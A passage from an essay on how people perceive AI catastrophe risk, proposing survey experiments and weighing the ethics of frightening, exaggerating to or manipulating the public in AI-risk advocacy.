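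Asking the same questions about nuclear war would help. A person who gives both dangers a 5 per cent chance but fears only nuclear war probably finds an AI catastrophe harder to picture. Someone who gives the same odds and fears neither may be numb to catastrophes in general. Researchers could also tell some respondents about an AI disaster that would kill a million people and others about one that would kill everybody, to see whether the second group reacts more strongly.

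Researchers could test the last column of the table by randomly assigning people to receive evidence, a vivid story or an achievable action. If the column is right, each should have the most effect on the group it is meant for. If vivid stories change the minds of people who rated a catastrophe very unlikely, those people may have lacked an image of the danger as much as evidence for it.

Some people will fit none of the groups because they believe in the danger, fear it and think governments could reduce it, but care more about other problems. Rethink Priorities found that 36 per cent of those who disagreed with the 2023 sentence mentioned other priorities. Ranking problems differently is a political disagreement and may not involve any failure of imagination.

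### Is it right to frighten people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm, and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial and argues, as its title suggests, that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. Schools, for example, hold fire drills without expecting a fire. This is a good defence of discussing the risk, but it doesn't justify making the risk sound more likely than the speaker believes it is.

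Anders's deliberate exaggeration was easier to defend in 1956, when his readers at least knew that the weapon existed and what it had done. With AI, the probability of catastrophe is the main thing people need to know and cannot check for themselves. If they later discover that a campaigner inflated it, they may ignore the next warning even if it is correct.

Persuasion can also make people too sure of themselves. At the Harvard event, people who had known only a little about the subject became 0.8 points more confident in their estimates on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. Experts who have studied the question for years still disagree widely, and a speaker who leaves newcomers more certain after an hour should at least tell them so.

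Fear does harm even when the warning is honest. If AI turns out to be safe, some people will have spent years dreading it, and some may have given up plans to have children or study. These harms are small beside a catastrophe that a warning could have prevented, so they don't justify silence. But they are a good reason not to cause more fear than is useful, particularly as the most frightening messages in health research worked no better than moderately frightening ones.

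Personalised warnings also risk manipulating people, because a story may be harder to resist the more closely it fits someone's life. In *The As-If Machine*, participants were told about the general scenario in advance and could reject any suggestion from the AI. The researchers believe this reduced the risk of manipulation without removing it.

Campaigns about nearer harms can be dishonest in a less obvious way, by not disclosing that their organisers are also worried about extinction. A mother who signs a petition to protect her son from chatbots may not know that its organisers chose the subject because messages about extinction tested badly. If they tell her that they want safety tests both to protect children and to reduce the risk of extinction, she can decide whether she agrees with each reason.
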